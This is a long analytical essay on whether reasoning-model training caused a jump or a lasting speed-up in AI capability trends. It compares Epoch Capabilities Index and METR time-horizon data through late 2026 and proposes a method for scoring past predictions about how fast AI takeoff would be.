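The jump equaled about nine months of earlier progress, but the steeper slope has mattered more since then. The older trend line would have reached about 144 by June 2026, while the reasoning line reached 162. The jump accounts for less than 5 points of that 18-point lead, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

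Reasoning training may not fully explain the faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's finding that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research.

Individual models also scatter widely around the lines. On the day o1-mini was released, Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the next non-reasoning model's score ran from about 127 to 138. o1-mini scored 136.6, so it did not clearly break the old trend by itself. The full o1 did in December, when it scored 142.7 and the upper limit was about 139.

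Five of the ten models on the older line came out after o1-mini, so a forecaster in September 2024 could not have known their scores. AI Impacts' method uses only earlier data. Including the five later models also raises the old rate, which makes the jump look like fewer years of progress. A line through only GPT-4 (126.19 in March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00 in June 2024) rises by 3.0 points a year and reaches 130.7 on 12 September 2024. o1-mini was 5.9 points above that line, or about two years ahead. By December the line reached 131.5, and o1 was 11.2 points above it, or nearly four years ahead.

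Different starting points give different results. The line from GPT-3.5 uses slightly older ECI scores, which Epoch AI extended back to December 2021.

| Old trend | Points a year | o1-mini's lead | o1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten non-reasoning record-setters | 6.4 | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
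| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |

The line from GPT-4 gives the largest jump, but it depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90 per cent interval of 120.8 to 130.1. At the lower end, the old rate would be 7.3 points a year and o1-mini would be only 0.7 years ahead. At the upper end, there would have been no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the lead in years would be meaningless. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.9, which suggests that the March figure may be too high.

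None of these estimates comes near the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, but this is weak evidence that progress was smooth, because almost no model could have met that threshold. At 6.4 points a year, ten years of progress is 64 points, while the whole gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 was 36. Even at 3.0 points a year, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161, which no OpenAI model passed until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

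### METR's doubling times

The other long-running measure is METR's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the result. METR runs each model six times on each task through a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes their output back to it.

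In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, removing some faulty ones, and remeasured 14 of the models. The table compares how long the time horizon took to double with each set of tasks.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year. With 131 days it grows about 7-fold, and with 89 days about 17-fold. These figures cover overlapping periods, not successive ones. The trend since 2024 also begins before o1, so it is a poor measure of what reasoning models changed.

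Adding new tasks was enough to cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but it still uses the old measurements for models from before 2023.

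Measuring AI capability by how long tasks take people may exaggerate the growth in 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's data on 26 models to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compares this with how long the task takes a person. For tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time. A model that completes half of the 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to complete half of the 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger improvement, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten.

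The leading models went through this easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1. Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from measuring difficulty by human time. The same argument makes the growth after o1 harder to dismiss, since later models had to handle tasks whose difficulty does rise with length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

Another problem is that few people have completed long tasks under timed conditions. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. One of the researchers behind the time horizon warned on METR's website in January 2026 that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. Estimates for individual models are also very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent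 confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while accounting for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Counting failed human attempts made the horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer, but lengthening them all by a similar factor barely changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope.

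In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the same trend had a doubling time of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might push the horizon to eight hours by then, but progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than before, without any very large jump. METR's measure therefore showed faster progress within a year of o1, even on the older set of tasks, where the trend is less steep.

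### A change that seems to begin before o1

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should start in September 2024, when o1-preview was released. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using ECI scores up to December 2025, dated it to 8 April 2024. The researchers fitted a line that could bend once and, from 5,000 possible dates for the bend, chose the one that gave the smallest error. The rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 per cent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before o1-preview's release. The same kind of fit on METR's time horizons put the change in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40 per cent.

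The bend is fairly well supported. When the researchers resampled the data 2,000 times, a line with a bend fit better than a straight one in 80 to 90 per cent of the samples, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. But they had only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI cautions that the ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

The method could also give too early a date. Its two segments have to meet, so it cannot fit a sudden jump in scores. If scores did jump in September 2024 and then rose faster, the steeper segment would have to begin months earlier to reach the higher scores. The two lines from Epoch AI's September 2026 update are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so they cross 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A line with one bend would tend to put the change near February, even if nothing had changed until o1-mini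 came out.

In April 2026, Epoch AI avoided this difficulty by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows for a jump. This method sorts models by how developers trained them, so it does not have to find a date for any jump. But it assumes that non-reasoning models improved at a constant rate, and they appear not to have, judging by their ECI scores. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the record score rose by only 0.3 points, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls GPT-4's time at the top of the index a record run. Over the following year, the best score without reasoning training rose by 11.1 points, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5.

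Non-reasoning models had therefore sped up too. If GPT-4's true score was close to the 121.9 of its June 2023 version, the first year's gain was closer to 5 points than 0.3, but the second year's was still more than twice as large. Reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year, only about a quarter more than 11. This comparison suggests that much of the acceleration began before o1 or affected both kinds of model, and that the new training mainly added the jump. The evidence is thin because it depends on three models' scores, each uncertain by several points.

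METR's original measurements show a similar pattern. In November 2023 the longest time horizon was about 9 minutes, for a version of GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, raised it to 19 minutes in June 2024. o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September, and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without reasoning training, reached 30 minutes in October. o1 reached 39 minutes in December. The largest increase in 2024 therefore came from a chat model, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily.

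One possible explanation is that developers were already using reinforcement learning with automatic checks on chat models, without training them to write very long chains of thought. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming, where automatic checks are easiest. The October version of that model also improved, although its pretraining loss hardly changed. If this explanation is right, o1 was a large step in a change of training methods that had begun some months earlier, and the path to it was more gradual than the release dates suggest.

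Better training data could have had the same effect. Developers may have filtered their text more carefully and added more worked solutions and programming material, which would help both kinds of model. Chat models released after o1 could also have learned from the answers of reasoning models. That might explain why GPT-4.5 and its immediate predecessors did so well, but not why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

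Any acceleration may also lack an exact start date. Epoch AI notes that its method of detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more gradual. Longer answers, more reinforcement learning and training on chains of thought all spread through the industry over the same few months, so trend lines cannot separate their effects.

### The tasks and settings behind the scores

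The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, the subjects best suited to RLVR, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, but this doesn't show that growth in those fields became faster in 2024. Levels also differ greatly between fields, and a METR researcher estimates that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

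A single index can also hide differences between developers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Anthropic's models did better on software benchmarks and worse on mathematics than their overall ECI would predict. A different mix of benchmarks would therefore change which models set the records and how far o1 was above the trend.

It is also unclear how much the older models reasoned during testing, and better prompts might have removed part of the jump. By 2024 most chat models wrote out their steps by default on mathematics, so the problem is probably worse for the first GPT-4 than for GPT-4o. METR's revision offers some evidence that test conditions matter. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with METR's old evaluation software and 6.0 minutes with the new, and METR concluded that the model was somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

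The reasoning models, by contrast, had generous settings. Epoch AI's earlier data list o1 and o3 at high reasoning effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens for thinking. The gap between the two ECI lines is therefore between chat models giving short answers and reasoning models giving long ones. If better prompts had raised every chat model's score by 2 points, the jump in September 2024 would shrink from 4.7 points to 2.7, or from about nine months of progress to five, and the difference between the slopes would stay the same. If they had raised only the scores of GPT-4 and the other early models, the old trend would be flatter, and the change in the rate of progress with reasoning models would look larger.

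## Forecasts that the faster pace would fade, and the record to December 2026

In 2025 and early 2026, several forecasters expected AI progress to return to its old rate because developers could not keep increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning as fast as they had. If the gains since 2024 came from that rapid growth in compute, progress would slow once it ended. Models would stay ahead of the old trend line, but their lead would stop growing.

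### Why reinforcement learning was cheap to scale

The first reasoning models needed very little reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* compares an estimated $1 million for this stage of R1's training with the tens of millions that leading developers often spent on pretraining a single model. As long as reinforcement learning is such a small share of the training cost, a tenfold increase in it hardly changes the total. The table assumes that reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute.

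| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

The first two tenfold increases together only double the total. The third multiplies it by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* turned this into a forecast. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly meaning reinforcement learning compute, and o3 came four months after o1. At that pace, reinforcement learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year. The total training compute of leading models was growing only about fourfold a year, and the largest runs used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If reinforcement learning already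 used more than a thousandth of the compute of these runs, it would catch up with them within about a year. After that, it too could grow only fourfold a year.

This matters because scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps, and a fourfold increase is 0.6 of a step. So once reinforcement learning caught up, the yearly gain from adding more of it would fall by about four fifths.

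The forecast's starting point was uncertain. Epoch AI relied on an outside estimate that R1's reinforcement learning had used 20 per cent as much compute as the pretraining of its base model. DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000 is only about 5 per cent of the roughly $6 million that Epoch AI gives for the base model. A fourfold error barely affects the forecast, because compute that grows tenfold every four months quadruples in less than three months.

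Epoch AI cautioned that developers might run out of suitable problems even sooner, or that the training might not carry over to work outside mathematics and programming. But progress might also continue after compute growth slowed, if most of the progress so far had come from better data and algorithms.

### Ord's exchange rates

Toby Ord, who had already attributed most of the first reasoning gain to longer thinking, made a more pessimistic argument in October 2025. It has four steps:

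1. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raises the score on AIME, the mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 per cent.
2. In the same graphs, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raises it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The line is half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times as much.
3. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times as much inference compute has a similar effect.
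4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so a step of that size would take about 1,000,000 times as much of it.

Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. In July 2025, the AI company xAI launched its Grok 4 model with a chart suggesting that the model's reinforcement learning already used as much compute as its pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. From that level, another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by a million, and Ord calculated that this would take five years of the world's electricity production.

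He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. He believed that pretraining compute had also stopped growing quickly, and that longer thinking was therefore the only kind of scaling left.

### How well the arithmetic holds

OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its o1 graphs, and Ord inferred that each axis covers a hundredfold range. The conclusion depends on that inference, because if the training graph covered only a tenfold range, reinforcement learning would be about as effective as inference compute.

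A graph from the launch of o3 offers a partial check. It shows the AIME score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as compute grows 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 points on the o1 graph. At these rates, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes between 4,000 and 7,500 times as much reinforcement learning, which Ord rounds up to 10,000. OpenAI's presenters did not explain which compute the o3 graph measures. Epoch AI argued that it must be reinforcement learning alone, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute could hardly score 25 per cent on AIME.

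The figure of 1,000,000 is much less certain because it combines two rough exchange rates. If a GPT-sized step were worth a 100-fold increase in inference compute instead of a 1,000-fold increase, the figure would fall to 10,000. Ord also took the slope for reinforcement learning from a single mathematics competition and applied it to general ability.

A bigger problem is that each graph shows what more compute does for one developer's methods at one time. A stronger base model, better training problems or a better algorithm can raise the whole curve without any extra compute. Ord's arithmetic can show that scaling up a given method is expensive, but it predicts slower progress only if methods improve slowly. Greenblatt replied to Ord that models use more compute partly because they do larger tasks, but this concerns the cost of inference and doesn't affect this part of the argument.

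### A forecast for METR's time horizons

In early 2026, a forecaster applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. Their best guess was that reinforcement learning would soon take up a large share of training compute, and that the doubling time would return from about 3.5 months to the earlier 7 months by about the end of 2026.

Even then, two years of faster growth would have left horizons roughly eleven times as long as on the old trend, because they would have doubled almost seven times instead of about three and a half. This two-year lead would last, and on a graph covering several decades it would look like a level jump. The forecaster also allowed that AI models might instead begin to speed up AI research, accelerating progress further.

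METR's original measure could not settle whether the forecast was right. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But doubling every seven months is also exponential, so this alone doesn't refute the forecast.

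Results on the new tasks do support Epoch AI's concern about work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The capabilities index to November 2026

The evidence is clearer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the reasoning models' trend did not flatten. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

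The line that Epoch AI fitted to these models ends in June 2026, so later scores can be compared with a projection that did not use them. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives the newest record, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Trend line | Record score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 162.0 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | +0.5 |
| 13 August | 164.5 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | −2.0 |
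| 9 November | 167.9 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | +6.1 |

During the summer, the forecasts of a slowdown looked plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about 2 points below the trend, and neither set a record. Then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169 and Fable 5.2 reached 174, about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for 9 November ran from 164.4 to 173.9, so Fable 5.2's score was at its upper edge. If progress had returned in June to the older rate of 6 points a year, the record would have been about 165.

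The scores may not be exactly comparable because the index uses a new statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents it as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. If GPT-5 still scores 150, the new method would have to stretch the scale above it by a third to turn a score of 168 into 174. A smaller change could easily move Fable 5.2 back inside the interval, so its score is only modest evidence of a further acceleration, but much stronger evidence against a return to the old rate.

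Fast progress on the index doesn't guarantee equally fast progress in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. The internal work is messier than METR's tasks, so shorter horizons are unsurprising, but the slower growth suggests that the index overstates the pace of progress on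 such work.

### Better models without much larger training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Some of these models advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

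In May 2025, Epoch AI put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Many 2026 models were therefore far more capable than o3 without using more training compute than the largest 2025 runs.

Ord's exchange rates can be used to estimate how much of this improvement reinforcement learning compute could explain. R1's reinforcement learning took at most 147,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations at the rate that Epoch AI uses for similar chips. Even with no pretraining, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could have used only about 600 times as much. By Ord's rates, a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, so a 600-fold increase is equivalent to about 8.4 times the pretraining. At fourfold growth a year, ordinary scaling would take about a year and a half to provide that much, and the older index trend gained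 10 points over that length of time.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18 points more than R1. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Opus 4.8 was among the models below 10²⁶ operations. If so, either reinforcement learning had become much more effective for the same compute, or much of the improvement came from something else. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies and have different base models. It also overstates the effect of compute, because the older trend included gains from better algorithms.

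Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the compute-based forecasts considerably. Ord may have been right that scaling up reinforcement learning gives poor returns, but progress depended less on that scaling than the forecasts assumed. Epoch AI had raised this possibility in May 2025.

The statement does not show that compute has stopped mattering because, as Nesov pointed out, it covers only "most" models. The largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. One outside estimate for Mythos is about 10²⁷, although Kaplan says that public estimates have typically been too high. If Fable 5.2 set its record because of a much larger training run, part of its lead over the trend could be another one-off gain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted scores on Anthropic's index and found that they matched quite well with a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63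 times as steep as before.

Better algorithms may also depend on large amounts of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves only a tenth of the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Researchers who discovered such a design in a large run would count it as algorithmic progress, although it would have been almost no use a few years earlier. Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

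### Pretraining and AI's part in its own development

Ord's belief that pretraining had stalled also looks out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Better pretraining could therefore keep progress going even if the gains from reinforcement learning faded.

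However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and oaoage relays Kaplan's warning that the training recipe and the test format can both shift such figures. More pretraining on similar code might lower the loss without improving general ability as much.

AI research done by AI may also be speeding up progress. METR favors this explanation for the acceleration since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured this acceleration at Anthropic but had no decisive evidence of its cause. Mowshowitz gives METR's broader estimate as about 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

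A small experiment shows that newer models can speed up at least some of this research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. But this pilot tested only one task, and research also involves choosing what to work on, which models still do badly.

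nostalgebraist (2024) offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that turned to METR's findings in late 2026. In this account, the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. The cause may be the same large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic's models a year later.

Epoch AI's scores partly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Fable 5. But OpenAI's best score also sped up, from about 13 points a year before October 2025 to about 21 a year between then and April 2026, which a late start at Anthropic would not explain. The evidence from OpenAI is weak, because the later rate is only 16.5 points a year if counted from GPT-5 in August 2025.

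If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speed-up could still fade once its reinforcement learning can grow no faster than its total compute. If AI research is the main cause of the speed-up, each better model should help produce the next one sooner. McCandlish expects that progress could accelerate this way even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's unreleased models show no slowdown yet. Kaplan's charts include three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2.

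## How a takeoff scorecard should record the change

A scorecard of old takeoff predictions now has to include a jump in late 2024, equal to between a few months and almost four years of earlier progress, and a faster pace that had not faded by November 2026. People disagree about whether these developments are evidence for a gradual takeoff, sudden breaks, or neither.

### Longer thinking as a preview

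Soon after o1's release, some gradualists argued that reasoning models make takeoff smoother. If a model does better when it thinks for longer, a developer can learn roughly what its next model will be able to do by giving the current one a hundred times the inference compute. A developer who fears that the next model could design a biological weapon can ask the current model, already tested for safety, to attempt the design with the extra compute. If the current model fails, the next one should also fail with ordinary compute. Developers could then discover dangerous abilities one at a time, before training a larger model that has several of them at once.

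*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from January 2025, notes that o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 for a single task on the ARC-AGI benchmark. If the first human-level AI is that expensive to run, the essay argues, its developer could afford far fewer copies than Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, had warned of. He had said that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

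Previews work only while the training method stays the same, so they are least reliable when developers would most want them, just before the method changes. Voting over many answers barely raised GPT-4o's score on AIME, which gave almost no hint of how well o1 would do. Previews worked better once the new training existed. By choosing among 1,000 answers, o1 scored at least as high on AIME as the best result on OpenAI's launch graph for o3.

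High running costs may not slow takeoff for long either. If they fall tenfold a year, as the January 2025 essay estimated, three years of decline would offset a thousandfold increase. A model that is expensive to run can also be fast. At 100 tokens a second, it could do a month of human thinking in about two and a half hours, if a person thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day. The first AI able to solve month-long research problems could therefore speed up AI research immediately, even at a high price per problem.

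### A cheap change of method

People who expected breaks can point out that reasoning training cost little, and that reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index as other models. On this view, engineers steadily improve one method until somebody finds another that improves faster, and the pace changes when they switch. Gwern compared this to transport. Breeders have made horses perhaps a quarter faster since the mid-1800s, but an investor who relied on that trend would have missed cars and aircraft.

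Christiano agreed that faster-improving methods often replace slower ones, but argued that they usually start out worse and overtake the old method gradually. He guessed that about 10 per cent of progress on algorithms for problems people care about comes from big jumps. Reasoning training did start out worse, in the form of STaR. But Yudkowsky said in 2021 that after any fast takeoff, people would be able to find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. Both views therefore predict precursors, so finding one doesn't favor either.

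In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts a much larger break, in which somebody invents a new kind of AI that is far stronger and needs much less compute, and the world has had little time to prepare for it. He does not treat reasoning models as the start of it. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* describes RLVR as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, the tendency to choose actions for their results.

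In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, though he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. Reasoning training may be another, milder exception, since it was cheap and researchers had published the idea well before o1. That gives some support to people who expect even a well-funded industry to overlook things, although a delay of a year or two is much shorter than Byrnes had in mind.

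The new method may not have caused most of the acceleration, which is the main objection to counting this as evidence for sudden breaks in progress. Chat models had also been improving faster, and the acceleration seems to have begun before o1. Several improvements arriving together would fit a gradual view better than one discovery would.

The jump was also small compared with the breaks that Yudkowsky and Byrnes have in mind. One researcher who disagreed with Byrnes in 2025 still saw about a 10 per cent chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress would happen before AI can fully automate AI research. o1 either already was such a jump or fell well short of one, depending on which earlier models are used as the baseline.

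### Whether the dispute has been tested

Many people who expected a fast takeoff say that o1 doesn't test either side's predictions. They expected a sudden jump once AI could do AI research well enough to improve itself, and Christiano's own test concerns world output. One person who expected a fast takeoff admits to being mildly surprised by how smooth progress has been so far, but doesn't recall anyone making strong predictions about this period.

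OpenAI's o1 can't settle how takeoff will go, but it can still test the arguments behind the predictions. Christiano's argument that big leaps are rare in well-funded industries should apply before AI can improve itself as well as after, so the jump is some evidence against it. Yudkowsky's view implies little about this period, so the jump can't count for much in its favor.

The economic evidence is mixed. Christiano expected enormous investment before AI became extremely powerful, and this has happened. The researcher who disagreed with Byrnes thought this investment should shift the odds by about two to one towards a slower takeoff. But Christiano also expected weaker AI to transform the world first. By 2025, AI could win gold medals in mathematics while its effect on the economy was still small, which fits Yudkowsky's expectations better.

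The main disagreement is also becoming harder to describe as untested. If METR is right about the probable cause of the acceleration since October 2025, a weak form of self-improvement has begun, and progress since then is more relevant to the dispute than the 2024 jump. A scorecard should record the 2024 jump and the progress since October 2025 separately.

### Gains after release and gains at release

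Progress could become smoother if people stopped finding large gains in models that were already public, or if each new model brought a smaller change. Reasoning training may reduce the gains found after release but make the change at each release larger, because gains that developers train into a model beforehand all arrive on release day.

Better prompt wording now improves a model's results much less after release, because reasoning models write out their steps unprompted, but extra inference compute can still improve them a lot. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), this used 10 to 100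 times more inference compute and improved the results significantly. The best of four attempts solved one medium-difficulty problem and earned significant partial credit on two others.

A professor at UCLA then got gold-medal performance from the same model with a scaffold and no further training. The problems were public by then, so knowledge of them may have influenced the scaffold. Even so, the result suggests that a released model can have large unused abilities. Such abilities are less surprising than they were in 2022, because developers now know that more inference compute usually helps, but they are more expensive to use.

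The size of the jump at each release depends on how often a developer releases models. If two developers both improve at 14 index points a year, the public sees jumps of about 1.2 points from the one that releases a model every month and 7 points from the one that releases every six months.

Reasoning models give developers a new reason to delay releases. In a reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Gwern argued that a model like o1 is valuable mainly as a source of training data. When it solves a hard problem, the developer can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the clean solution. Gwern concluded that a developer might keep such models private and that outsiders might never see the intermediate ones. OpenAI delayed a release in July 2025, when it announced a model with gold-medal performance in mathematics and said it would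 not release that level of ability for many months.

Reasoning training has probably reduced the surprises from better prompts, but it has not made releases smoother. A scorecard should use the release date for when the public gained a capability and, if known, an earlier date for when the developer had it.

### A rule for recording each change

Six steps would prevent most of the confusion:

1. Write down the prediction, its date and its probability. Leave out any explanation that someone gave only after the event.
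2. Choose the measure and the baseline, and fit the old trend using only data from before the event.
3. Record the level jump in years of earlier progress. Record any change of rate separately, and wait for several later models before doing so.
4. Note whether the weights changed and whether each answer used more inference compute.
5. Count each gain once, even if it appears first through a prompt and later through training.
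6. Compare the probabilities that the two views gave to what happened.

For the last step, a common measure is

credit to view A over view B, in bits = log₂(probability from A ÷ probability from B)

If the outcome was twice as probable under view A as under view B, A scores one bit more than B. If neither view included a probability, the event can still be recorded on the scorecard, but credit for it can't be measured.

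The third step matters because a level jump and a rate change lead to different forecasts. In January 2025, Gwern raised the possibility of a level jump without a rate change, in which o1-style training was "one weird trick" that would lift benchmark scores once before progress returned to normal. A scorecard that recorded only "progress jumped" would mark that possibility as correct, even though the index kept rising at the faster rate.

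The fifth step prevents double counting. Suppose that before 2022 a forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance that a prompt would greatly improve a model's reasoning and, if that happened, a 90 per cent chance that developers would train models to reason the same way. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, which is 3.5 bits of surprise. Treating them as independent events with a 10 per cent chance each gives 1 per cent, or 6.6 bits. That nearly doubles the surprise, even though the second event was likely after the first.

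| | 2022 prompts | o1 | Faster pace since o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | GSM8K | Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Baseline | Largest PaLM model, answer only | Record-setting models before o1 | Record-setting models without reasoning training |
| Level jump | 39 points for PaLM, 2 points for the record | 0.6 to 3.7 years | Recorded under o1 |
| Rate change | None established | Too early to tell from one model | From 6 to 14 points a year, but partly under way before o1 |
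| New weights? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How to count it | One surprise about elicitation | A further surprise, but only for gains beyond ordinary chain of thought | A separate change with several possible causes |

The o1 column uses chat models as its baseline. That baseline already includes most of the 2022 gain, so that gain is not counted twice. The range from 0.6 to 3.7 years comes from different choices of earlier models. A scorekeeper should choose one set of earlier models before looking at the result, or report the whole range.

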